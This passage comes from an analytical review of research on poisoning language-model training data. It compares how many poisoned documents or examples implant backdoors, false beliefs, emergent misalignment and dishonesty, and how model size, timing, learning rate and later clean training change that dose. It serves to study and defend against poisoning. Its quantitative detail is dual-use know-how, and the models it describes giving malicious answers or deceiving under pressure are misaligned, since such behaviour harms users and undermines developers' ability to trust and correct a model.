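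Zhang and colleagues varied the dose only for gibberish, in tenfold steps from 0.1% down to 0.0001%. The effect was clear from 0.001% upward, and 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, the dose they used for the other behaviors. Because the gibberish effect had nearly reached its maximum at a tenth of that dose, comparing all four behaviors at 0.1% doesn't show how much more potent the gibberish poison was.

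### False facts

A model can be trained to favor a product or a false claim without a trigger, so the behavior affects everyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues used 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of facts, such as which of two mountains is taller. They trained on 40 versions of each question and tested on 10 others. If the poisoned data in one model was split equally among the 100 pairs, each pair received about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the training data. That is at the lower end of the 1 to 5 million tokens per fact that *Believe It or Not* found necessary in later training, although the two studies measured belief differently.

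Without a trigger, a poisoned model has no untriggered behavior to serve as a control. Even a clean model sometimes makes the same mistakes, so the response has to be measured as the increase over an unpoisoned model. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues added AI-written medical falsehoods to the Pile, a public training dataset. According to NYU Langone, where the team works, corrupting only 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at that dose. The 7% includes any errors a clean model would also make, so it can't go on a dose-response curve until the clean model's error rate is subtracted.

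The two doses of 0.001% may not be equivalent, because one was for a single false claim about a pair of mountains, while the other was for medical misinformation, which can include many separate claims on a topic. Tokens per claim would be a better unit, but few studies report it.

### Broad misbehavior from narrow examples

Some poisoned data changes a model's behavior in areas the data doesn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code and praised Nazis, which they called emergent misalignment. An attacker could cause it deliberately, or a developer could cause it accidentally by choosing training data carelessly.

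In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. Malicious answers to unrelated questions appeared when 25% of the examples (1,500) were subtly wrong health advice, but with insecure code they appeared only at 75% (4,500). Because the total never changed, we can't tell from this experiment whether the share or the number of bad examples matters.

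They also measured a pattern of activity inside the model that is associated with villainous characters in its training text. This pattern became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model's answers were still harmless. The dose at which an effect appears therefore depends on whether one measures the model's internal activity or its answers.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, repeated the exercise with other subjects, again with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. They used an AI judge to count harmful financial advice and, separately, malicious answers to questions unrelated to finance:

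| Share of bad examples | Number | Harmful financial advice (obvious errors in training) | Malicious answers elsewhere (obvious errors) | Malicious answers elsewhere (subtle errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 1,500 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 4,500 | 51% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 5,400 | 72% | 22.5% | 38.9% |

They conclude that even 10% bad data makes a model dramatically less safe, but these results do not support that. The results show that the same poison must make up a much larger share of the data to cause general misbehavior than to teach the behavior in the examples. Subtle errors did less harm than obvious ones at 75% bad data but more at 90%, as the last two columns show. Unless that reversal is noise, neither kind of error is more potent at every dose. Bad code produced no malicious answers at any share.

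A later experiment casts doubt on all these zeros. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave malicious answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, 22.3% of its answers were malicious at a share of 20%, and 25.0% at a share of 90%. The rate had therefore almost leveled off at a dose whose effect the standard questions had not revealed. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figures with the Python instruction were 31.2% and 43.3%.

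The model had, in effect, acquired an unintended backdoor triggered by code-like prompts. The clean data helps explain why. Every coding example in this mixture was insecure, so no example weakened the association between code and bad behavior. In the OpenAI experiment, the clean examples were secure code, the opposite of the poison, and it took far more insecure code to produce an effect. Neither study tested both mixtures in the same way, so this explanation is an inference.

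Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with recipes. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish. The fish recipes contained poisonous ingredients, and the rest were safe. The model gave malicious answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip, and to none from someone bored on a road trip.

The average curves don't show that, for certain questions, malicious answers were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code and became rarer as the share rose further. The pattern held when Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares. Most formulas for dose-response curves, including the one above, assume that more poison never reduces the effect.

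Results for open models are less consistent. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong medical advice to an ordinary fine-tuning dataset and tested whether models would lie under pressure. With 1% wrong advice, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score was 25% lower than the original model's, and Llama-3.1-8B's was 8% lower. On a separate test of deception, Qwen's rate rose from 18.9% with clean data to 22.8% with 2% wrong advice and 26.3% with 20%. The percentages imply about 180 test cases, so the rise from 18.9% to 22.8% is only seven answers. Llama's rate showed no clear trend, with 21.1% at 5% wrong advice, 30.6% at 30% and 26.7% at 50%.

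*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from the same laboratory in Shanghai, also reports that training data with 1% to 5% bad examples can cause substantial dishonesty. Lowering the share from 50% reduces dishonesty only slightly, which suggests that dishonesty rises at low shares and then levels off.

Even within one dataset, some examples contribute more to the dose than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much individual training examples contribute to emergent misalignment. Models' judgments of which examples were harmful broadly matched, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. The same thousand examples of bad advice may therefore be a larger dose for one model than for another.

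### Which results can be compared?

| Source | Behavior | Trigger | Dose | Measured after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Fixed phrase | 250 documents (420,000 tokens) | Pretraining | Success in every run |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Fixed string | 0.001% of tokens (1 million) | Fine-tuning and DPO | Clear effect |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | Fixed string | 0.1% of tokens (100 million) | Fine-tuning and DPO | No consistent effect |
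| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command | Ordinary string | 0.1% of tokens (100 million) | Reinforcement learning | 50.9% of answers |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command | Rare string | 0.1% of tokens (100 million) | Reinforcement learning | 1.8% of answers |
| Hu and colleagues | Malicious command | Rare string | 0.0005% of tokens (500,000) | Reinforcement learning | 0.07% of answers, one run |
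| Alber and colleagues, as described by NYU Langone | Medical misinformation | None | 0.001% of training data | Training on the poisoned dataset | More harm than without poison |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Broad misbehavior | None | 25% of 6,000 examples (health) or 75% (code) | Fine-tuning | Effect appears |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Broad misbehavior | None | 75% of 6,000 examples (finance) | Fine-tuning | 5.0% to 9.5% of answers |
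| Dubiński and colleagues | Broad misbehavior | Code-like prompt | 20% of examples | Fine-tuning | 22.3% of answers (GPT-4o) |
| *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* | Dishonesty under pressure | None | 1% of examples | Fine-tuning | Honesty score 8% to 25% lower |

The rows for the malicious command can be compared with one another because they all describe the 4-billion-parameter model, although the test prompts differ and the lowest dose was run only once. The two studies of broad misbehavior with 6,000 examples are also similar enough to compare, and both found that it takes a large share of bad data to produce the misbehavior when the clean data cover the same subject. Percentages for fine-tuning are not comparable with those for pretraining because the datasets differ so much in size. A quarter of 6,000 fine-tuning examples is 1,500, which is fewer than the 2,500 documents that made up 0.0005%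 of a pretraining dataset.

Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both used 100 billion tokens, triggers that don't occur in ordinary text, and clean training afterwards. Gibberish was close to its maximum with 10 million poisoned tokens, while the malicious command appeared in only 1.8% of answers with 100 million. If more poison could bring the command to the same level, it would take more than ten times as much as gibberish did. The studies differed in their documents, clean data and later training, so the exact factor is unreliable, but a developer who judged the risk from gibberish alone would probably underestimate the dose that the malicious command needs.

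## Do larger models need less poison?

"Larger models are easier to poison" can mean three things. Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples than smaller ones. They may need the same number, which is a smaller share of a larger dataset. Or they may show a stronger effect when poison makes up the same share of their data. People often confuse these claims, partly because more than one can be true of the same models.

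Here is an invented example, in which a larger model needs less poison but a larger dataset dilutes it:

ED50 = 200 × N^(−0.3) × (D/20)^0.3

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, both in billions. The curves are S-shaped, with a steepness of 2 and a maximum of 100%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | ED50 (documents) | ASR with 200 documents | ASR with 200 documents per 20 billion tokens |
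|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 20 billion | 100 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 200 | 50% | 99% |

If both models train on the same data, the larger one needs half as many poisoned documents. If the larger model's training data grow in proportion to its size, it needs the same number as the smaller one, because the added data dilute the poison enough to cancel the effect of size. In both cases, the larger model responds more strongly at the same poisoning rate.

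The 99% ASR is weak evidence of susceptibility, because that model was trained on 2,000 poisoned documents rather than 200. Even if it had needed 1,000 documents to reach an ASR of 50%, five times as many as the small model needed, its ASR at 2,000 would still have been 80%.

More generally, suppose that ED50 is proportional to N^(−a) × D^b, where a measures how much model size helps the attacker and b measures dilution. An experiment that increases N and D in proportion measures only b − a.

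### Early results from instruction tuning

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to follow instructions. The training data had roughly 5,000 ordinary examples and 100 poisoned ones, which taught the models to treat any text mentioning a certain name as positive. On 13 tasks not in the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model mislabeled negative texts more than twice as often as the smallest model. The 11-billion-parameter model's error rate was no higher, but the 3-billion-parameter model's was already close to 100%, so the test could hardly have shown an increase.

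Another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite. A trigger designed to spoil the answer to any task lowered the smallest model's score by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0. That gap could be noise, since repeated runs in one setting of this attack gave drops from 8.0 to 43.5 points.

### Twenty-four models at the same dose

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024; AAAI 2025) reports a much broader comparison. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series: three versions of Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two of Qwen (1.5 and 2), two of Gemma (the original and Gemma 2), and Yi 1.5. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so the highest dose was 100 examples. Each model trained on its data for five epochs.

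The dataset was the same size for every model, so models trained at the same poisoning rate also saw the same number of poisoned examples. If larger models responded more strongly, that would suggest they need fewer poisoned examples.

One kind of poison consisted of answers to harmful requests, and another of hostile answers about Joe Biden. The third was a backdoor that made the model write insecure code if the prompt gave a certain year. An automated evaluation scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning. They then fitted this regression:

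gain in score = constant for the series + constant for the poisoning rate + β log N

The constant for each series means that β compares larger and smaller models within a series, rather than Llama with Qwen. After five passes through the data, the results were:

| Poison | β (standard error) | p-value | Extra gain for a model ten times larger | Range of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0 to 1 |
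| Political bias | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.09 | −1 to 1 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.06 | −1 to 1 |

The fourth column assumes natural logarithms. The estimated trend is positive for all three poisons, but the evidence is weakest for the only backdoor among them.

The scoring may exaggerate the trend. A harmful answer scores higher if it is specific and convincing, and insecure code scores higher if it is otherwise good. A larger model could therefore gain more points even if it misbehaved no more often. The p-values may also be too low. The paper describes the standard errors as clustered by model in one place and by series in another, and eight series would be a small number of clusters.

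Gemma 2 was an exception, because its larger versions were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues singled it out only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight series will look unusual partly by chance. They corrected for this by shrinking the estimate toward the average of the other series. The corrected β was still negative, at −0.063 for harmful answers (96% probability that the true trend was negative) and −0.141 for political bias (over 99%). For the code backdoor, the probability was only 64%.

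One proposed explanation for the Gemma 2 exception is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Another possibility is that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually vulnerable, in which case the larger ones have no special protection that could be copied. Without Gemma 2, the size trend is statistically significant for all three poisons in nearly every pass, but leaving out the worst-fitting series makes almost any trend look more consistent.

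### More exceptions in preference training

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, trained 22 models by DPO on preference data that were 3% poisoned. The poison taught the models to mention a chosen brand, politician or political topic after a trigger. The table shows how much more often poisoned models did so than clean ones, in percentage points averaged over four targets:

| Series | Increase in mentions, by number of parameters |
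|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 8 (0.5 billion), 29 (1.5 billion), 16 (3 billion), 31 (7 billion), 78 (14 billion), 54 (32 billion) |
| Qwen 1.5 | 37 (4 billion), 82 (14 billion) |
| OLMo | 10 (1 billion), 15 (7 billion) |
| Llama 2 | 67 (7 billion), 12 (13 billion) |
| Gemma 2 | 11 (2 billion), 9 (9 billion) |
| Yi 1.5 | 2.3 (6 billion), 0.7 (9 billion) |

Llama 2 has the sharpest decline, although Bowen and colleagues found a reversal only in Gemma 2. The target also mattered greatly. In the smaller Llama 2 model, mentions rose by 96 points for one target and by 4 for another, so comparing two sizes on a single target would be weak evidence about the effect of size in general.

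### Does the trend survive at low rates?

An attacker who poisons pretraining data will probably control far less than 0.5% of it, the lowest nonzero rate that Bowen and colleagues tested. To see whether the trend with model size fades at lower rates, they added a term β₃ log N × log p to the regression, where p is the poisoning rate and a positive β₃ means that the trend fades as p falls.

After one pass through the data, β₃ was 0.074 for harmful answers and 0.048 for political bias, both statistically significant. After five passes, it was close to zero for harmful answers and negative for political bias, which means the trend for political bias was stronger at lower rates. It was never clearly different from zero for the code backdoor. Bowen and colleagues conclude that the trend does not generally depend on the rate, but they warn against reading too much into this analysis.

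The warning is justified because the rates differ by only a factor of four. The results after one pass are the most relevant to pretraining, where a model often sees each document once. For harmful answers, the average β after one pass was 0.037. That average and the estimate of β₃ together imply a trend of roughly 0.08 at a rate of 2% and about zero at 0.5%.

This dataset is too small to test much lower rates, because 0.01% of 5,000 examples is half an example. Testing them would require adding clean data, and the result would then depend on dilution as well as model size.

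A pretraining study gives another reason not to assume that the trend continues. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that poisoning raised a model's perplexity on clean text by a relative amount of approximately Cε^k, where ε is the poisoning rate, and that both C and k increased with model size. A higher k means that the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls, so the gap between large and small models would narrow at lower rates, and eventually reverse if the formula still held there. The study measured general damage to a model rather than an implanted behavior, so it is only an example of how a trend at high rates can mislead.

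### Pretraining with fixed and growing datasets

In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues used the same dataset size and poisoning rate for every model, so the larger models had no extra poison. With the ordinary-string trigger, the malicious command appeared in 50.9% of the 4-billion-parameter model's answers, compared with 0.7% of the 0.6-billion-parameter model's. This is the strongest effect of model size in any of these pretraining experiments.

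It's not clear how many fewer documents the larger model would need, because converting those rates into a ratio of doses requires the steepness of the curve, which nobody has measured for this behavior. If both curves have a maximum of 100%, their ED50s differ by a factor of 12 with a steepness of 2, but only 3.5 with a steepness of 4.

The experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* also held the amount of data fixed. Only the backdoor that makes a model repeat its prompt was clearly stronger in larger models, and the researchers call the effect of model size an open question.

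In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) instead increased the training data in proportion to model size, pretraining models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. They added text that favored the attacker's company over a competitor, then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favoring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

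At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the increase over a clean model was 3.0 points for the smallest model and 11.2 for the largest. At 0.1%, it was about 20 points at every size, probably because the effect had reached its maximum.

The rise at 0.001% could pass for growing susceptibility, but the largest model had also seen 20 times as much poison. Multiplying the rate by the number of training tokens gives pairs of models that saw similar amounts:

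| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Increase (points) | Larger model | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

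With similar amounts of poison, the larger model responded more strongly in one pair and less strongly in three. These results support the claims that larger models need about the same amount of poison and that they respond more strongly at the same low poisoning rate. They don't suggest that larger models need less poison. But each larger model was trained on about ten times as much clean data as its partner, so dilution could be hiding an effect of size that would reduce the amount needed.

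Souly and colleagues use that idea to reconcile their constant count with the trend that Bowen and colleagues found, which would make a and b about equal in the formula above. But the Souly group's own checks with Pythia and in fine-tuning suggest that b is near zero. If the required count is also constant, a must be near zero too, and model size would hardly matter for those backdoors.

The tested doses were too far apart to show whether larger models need less poison. The 600-million-parameter model was trained on 24 billion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter model on 20 billion, which is nearly the same amount of data. For both, the smallest effective dose was between 100 and 250 documents, so the larger model could have needed anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.5 times as many documents as the smaller one.

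### Why size might matter

The most common explanation is that larger models learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues and Bowen and colleagues both cite Jared Kaplan and others, who found that larger models need less data to reach a given prediction error. Wan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their larger models reached the same rate of mislabeling after fewer passes through the data. Bowen and colleagues add that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. They propose checking whether the effect of model size is stronger for harmful behaviors than for harmless ones.

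Larger models may also memorize rare items better, because they have more spare capacity. Judging by Gu and colleagues' biography experiments, this should matter more for implanting many separate facts than for implanting a single rule. None of these poisoning experiments measured memorization separately.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a weak association through later training, but their measurements can't confirm this. The attack success rate was low right after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format, so it didn't show how well each model had learned the association. The larger models may have learned it better during pretraining rather than retained it better afterward.

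Graf and colleagues measured the effect before and after fine-tuning on clean data and found the opposite pattern. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift toward the attacker's company after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. A preference between companies may be easier to correct than a command tied to a trigger. Faster learning could also work against the attacker during fine-tuning, because a larger model may learn more from the clean examples too.

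Mathematical theory supports some of the claims about size, but only for much simpler models. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) proves a result about linear and logistic regression with defenses that limit the influence of unusual examples. With H honest examples and P poisoned ones, those defenses guarantee nothing once the model has 169(H/P)² parameters, or about 169 million if one example in a thousand is poisoned. A larger model is therefore more exposed at a fixed poisoning rate, although losing the guarantee does not mean that an attack will succeed. If P stays fixed and H grows in proportion to model size, the limit grows as the square of model size, so larger models fall further below it. The theorem therefore does not predict that a constant number of poisoned examples will keep working as models grow.

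*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) addresses dilution instead, using a model with a single neuron. As the poisoned share π falls, the trigger strength an attacker needs grows as π^(−1/2) if the neuron's features are fixed, but only as π^(−1/4) if the neuron can learn them. When the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times stronger with fixed features and ten times stronger with learned ones. The paper offers this as a reason why the required number of examples stays constant in large models. But the trigger must still become stronger, so the result better explains why dilution has a weak effect than why it would have none.

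### Sign, size and consistency

The best-supported claim is that larger models trained on proportionally more data respond at least as strongly as smaller ones at the same poisoning rate, mainly because their training data contains more poison. For gibberish and for preferences between companies, the evidence also supports a roughly constant dose across model sizes, in documents or tokens.

The claim that larger models need fewer examples is less certain. With the data held fixed, susceptibility increases with size more often than it decreases, but the effect varies too much between model series and behaviors for a single estimate to be useful. A developer therefore can't assume that the next larger model in a series will be either more or less susceptible.

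A direct test would combine several model sizes with several dataset sizes, at enough doses to locate each dose-response curve. The 2026 experiments cover only some of these combinations. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, but at only one model size. Hu and colleagues mostly kept the dataset fixed while varying model size, and Graf and colleagues always increased model size and dataset size together.

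## Does it matter when the poison arrives, and does it wear off?

Suppose one person takes 70 mg of a drug on Monday and another takes 10 mg a day for a week. Both take the same total dose, but if the body breaks down the drug within hours, the second person never has much more than 10 mg in the blood. Toxicologists therefore separate the total dose from the dose rate (how fast a substance arrives) and elimination (how fast the body gets rid of it). A count of poisoned documents is a total dose, so it leaves out how densely the documents were packed, when the model saw them and how much clean training followed.

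### Haber's rule

The simplest theory of dose rate is Haber's rule, named after the German chemist Fritz Haber, who studied poison gases in the early 1900s:

C × t = k

Here C is the concentration of a gas, t is how long an animal breathes it, and k is a constant for a given gas and effect. Half the concentration takes twice as long to do the same harm, so the harm depends only on the total dose.

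The rule often fails. *Time-Cumulative Toxicity of Neonicotinoids* uses a more general form, C × t^n = k. Suppose a concentration of 100 units has some effect in 10 minutes. If n is 1, producing the same effect in 20 minutes takes 50 units, so the total exposure is unchanged. If n is 2, it takes only 25 units, so spreading the exposure out halves the total needed. Some carcinogens behave this way, and the paper attributes values of 1 or more to irreversible binding in the body. Values below 1 occur when the binding slowly reverses, and spreading the exposure out then raises the total needed. Another version, in *Kinetic interpretation of log-logistic dose-time response curves*, includes a threshold that the concentration must exceed for exposure time to have any effect.

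Even a test that supports Haber's rule can be imprecise. *Long-term field-realistic exposure to a next-generation pesticide, flupyradifurone, impairs honey bee behaviour* estimated n at 1.13, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.49. Doubling the exposure time could therefore have raised the total lethal dose by as much as 23% or lowered it by as much as 29%. According to *Reduced Life Expectancy Model for Effects of Long Term Exposure*, most toxicity data don't include exposure time as a variable, so they can't show how the lethal dose depends on it.

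For data poisoning, C is the number of poisoned examples in each batch that contains poison, and t is the number of such batches. Their product is the total number of poisoned examples, so the claim that only this total matters is a form of Haber's rule.

### Packing more poison into each batch

Souly and colleagues varied both parts of the product in Pythia, using the switch from English to German as the implanted behavior. They started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) halfway through pretraining. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch.

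At any given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned examples however far apart the poisoned batches were. At higher densities, it needed only slightly fewer steps, and so more poisoned examples in total. This corresponds to n above 1 in the general formula.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps (adjustments of its parameters) on poisoned data to learn the behavior. Common optimizers, the algorithms that calculate these adjustments, limit the size of each step, so a batch with five times as much poison doesn't move the parameters five times as far. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

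The effect of poison density probably matters little in a realistic attack. Pythia's pretraining has 143,000 batches of 1,024 sequences, so if 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, there is about an 80% chance that no two share a batch. The lowest density in the experiment was about 100 poisoned sequences per batch. If anything, experiments with dense poison overestimate how many poisoned documents an attacker would need, although scattered poison gives the model more time to forget between documents.

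### Early, late or spread evenly

In fine-tuning, position matters much more. Souly and colleagues took the Llama backdoor that unlocks harmful answers and placed the poisoned examples at the start, at the end or evenly throughout the data. The matching refusals moved with them, so the rest of the data was ordinary harmless instructions. They tried this with a constant learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the parameters, and with one that fell steadily during training:

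| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Most effective | Most effective |
| All at the end | Effective with 100 or more examples | Ineffective |
| All at the start | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |

The effect of poison at the start of training mostly wears off, and poison at the end has little effect if the training updates have become tiny by then. Spreading the poison evenly through training avoids both problems.

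One result doesn't fit this account. With a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples had some lasting effect at the start of fine-tuning but none at the end, even though no later training could have undone their effect. The harmless examples that came first must have made the backdoor harder to learn. In support of this, fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end of a dataset of 1,000 than at the end of one of 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for why harmless data would do that. The order of training can evidently change how strongly an example affects the model, as well as how long the effect lasts.

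The researchers found no such resistance in pretraining. They took Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into pretraining and trained each on fully poisoned batches at the same low learning rate. All three had a high ASR after four batches, although the last had seen four times as much clean text as the first. However, four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, so a difference of a few hundred between checkpoints could easily have gone unnoticed, even though that is more than the entire dose in the gibberish experiments.

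The test also measured ASR immediately after the poison, so it shows how easily a model learns a backdoor at each stage but not how much of an early backdoor would remain at the end of training. Work on memorized text gives some indication. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of 1-billion-parameter models. The finished model had not memorized insertions that came only in the first quarter of training, but it had memorized more when they came only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout.

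The effect of timing was less clear in an older study, *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022). An image classifier forgot examples sooner if they came very early in training, but for language models it made little difference whether they came 10% or 50% of the way through. Neither study tested backdoors, and a rule that many documents repeat in different words may well last longer than a particular passage.

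### The learning rate changes the dose

Souly and colleagues also varied the learning rate in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets users multiply a default value. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples to switch to German after a trigger. Pushing the ASR above 80% took 90 poisoned examples with a multiplier of 1 and 20 with a multiplier of 16. Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at a higher learning rate.

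Raising the learning rate had a larger effect on this model than a hundredfold increase in clean data. But the effect was smaller than it would have been if doubling the learning rate were equivalent to doubling the number of examples. In that case, the higher setting would have needed only about six examples. So an experimenter can't correct for the learning rate by multiplying it by the number of examples.

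The learning rate usually falls during pretraining, so the model takes smaller steps on documents it sees late, but fewer clean documents follow them. The Pythia experiments don't show which of these opposing effects is stronger over a whole run. With the original learning rates restored, the three checkpoints needed roughly the same number of poisoned batches, but results were noisier at the earliest one, where the rate was highest.

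Testing one model repeatedly as it sees more poison is a low-compute way to estimate a dose-response curve, but timing also complicates the results. *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (2026) used this method on a model of protein sequences, raising the poisoning rate gradually to 0.1% within a single run. The higher doses come later in the run, at a different learning rate and with less time for their effects to fade. A low dose measured partway through also differs from a complete run at that dose, which would include more clean data after that point.

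### Does a backdoor have a half-life?

If a backdoor's trigger never appears in clean text, training on clean text neither reinforces nor contradicts the backdoor. After the last poisoned example, the training loss therefore no longer depends on how the model responds to the trigger, but updates that improve its predictions on other text can gradually erase the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues trained the last Pythia checkpoint on five fully poisoned batches, then on clean text for the remaining 1,000 or so steps of its schedule. The attack success rate fell slowly, roughly logarithmically, while near-trigger accuracy, which the poison had lowered, recovered quickly. An early backdoor may therefore become more precise as it weakens, and so harder to find by accident.

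Elimination of a drug is often exponential, which means that the same fraction disappears in every equal period, and a half-life describes it completely. Logarithmic decay instead removes the same number of percentage points each time the amount of training doubles. Here is an invented backdoor for which the two descriptions agree on the first two measurements:

| Clean steps | ASR with logarithmic decay | ASR with exponential decay |
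|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 200 | 80% | 80% |
| 400 | 70% | 63% |
| 800 | 60% | 39% |
| 1,600 | 50% | 15% |
| 3,200 | 40% | 2% |

If the decay is logarithmic, most of the backdoor is still there after 1,600 steps. Someone who stopped after 200 steps and assumed exponential decay would calculate a half-life of about 590 steps and conclude that the backdoor would soon be gone.

Another Pythia experiment is harder to reconcile with a half-life. The researchers implanted the backdoor using three mixtures of batch density and frequency, each until the ASR was close to 100%, and then trained on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The three backdoors faded differently, and one fell faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Two exponential curves that start at the same height never cross, so unless the crossing was noise, at least one of these backdoors did not have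 a constant half-life. With only three mixtures, the researchers drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

A model that has barely learned the backdoor and one that has seen ten times as much poison can both have an ASR near 100%, and the difference in strength will show only after further training. Toxicologists have a related problem, because a substance may leave the blood quickly but remain in bone or fat, so they sometimes fit two half-lives. Two half-lives might describe backdoors better than one, but three curves are too few to test this.

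In the longest fine-tuning test, Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 harmless ones. The backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell to nearly zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples.

Later training can change the shape of the dose-response curve as well as its height. In the smallest model that Graf and colleagues trained, the shift toward the attacker's company faded by different proportions at different doses:

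| Poisoning rate | Increase before fine-tuning (points) | Increase after fine-tuning (points) | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |

Raising the dose from 0.01% to 0.1% nearly doubled the effect measured before fine-tuning, but increased the effect measured afterwards by only about a third. Fine-tuning removed the largest share of the effect at the highest dose, so no single rate of loss fits all three doses.

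Testing too early can also understate an effect. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the model produced the malicious command more often during clean training as it learned the chat format. A low score doesn't prove that an effect is gone for good. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses that language models had memorized and found that some disappeared from the models' output, then came back at later checkpoints.

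### How forgetting could turn a count into a share

Forgetting affects whether the dose should be a count or a share. Suppose that k poisoned examples are spread evenly over T training steps, that each adds one unit to the backdoor's strength, and that this strength has a half-life of H steps. The strength left at the end is

k × (1 − 2^(−T/H)) × H / (T ln 2).

For 250 poisoned examples, this gives:

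| Half-life | Strength after 10,000 steps | Strength after 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 250 | 250 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 249 | 242 |
| 10,000 steps | 180 | 36 |
| 1,000 steps | 36 | 3.6 |

If the half-life is much longer than the training, only the number of poisoned examples matters. If it is much shorter, training for ten times as long with the same number leaves a tenth of the strength, as it would if the poisoned share of the data determined the result. Count and share are therefore the two extremes of one model, and the speed of forgetting determines which better predicts the result.

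Memorized text seems to lie nearer the second extreme. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts, the same number of times, into datasets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the larger dataset memorized less of the inserted text. They point out that a larger dataset also puts more training between the copies. The number of poisoned documents needed to make a model produce gibberish is nearly constant, which suggests that models forget this behavior much more slowly.

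Pythia's language backdoor, however, weakened measurably within about 3,000 steps, or 2% of a full pretraining run. If it had kept decaying exponentially at an appreciable rate, the number of poisoned examples needed should rise steeply with the length of training. Logarithmic decay could explain why it doesn't, because some of the effect of each exposure would last long enough for the next to add to it. The language and gibberish backdoors also trained different behaviors, and Souly and colleagues did not measure how fast the gibberish backdoor fades.

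### Training directly against the behavior

Developers use safety training to oppose bad behavior directly rather than relying on random forgetting. Souly and colleagues simulated this for the German backdoor by training on German questions answered in English. These examples work against the behavior even if no one knows the trigger.

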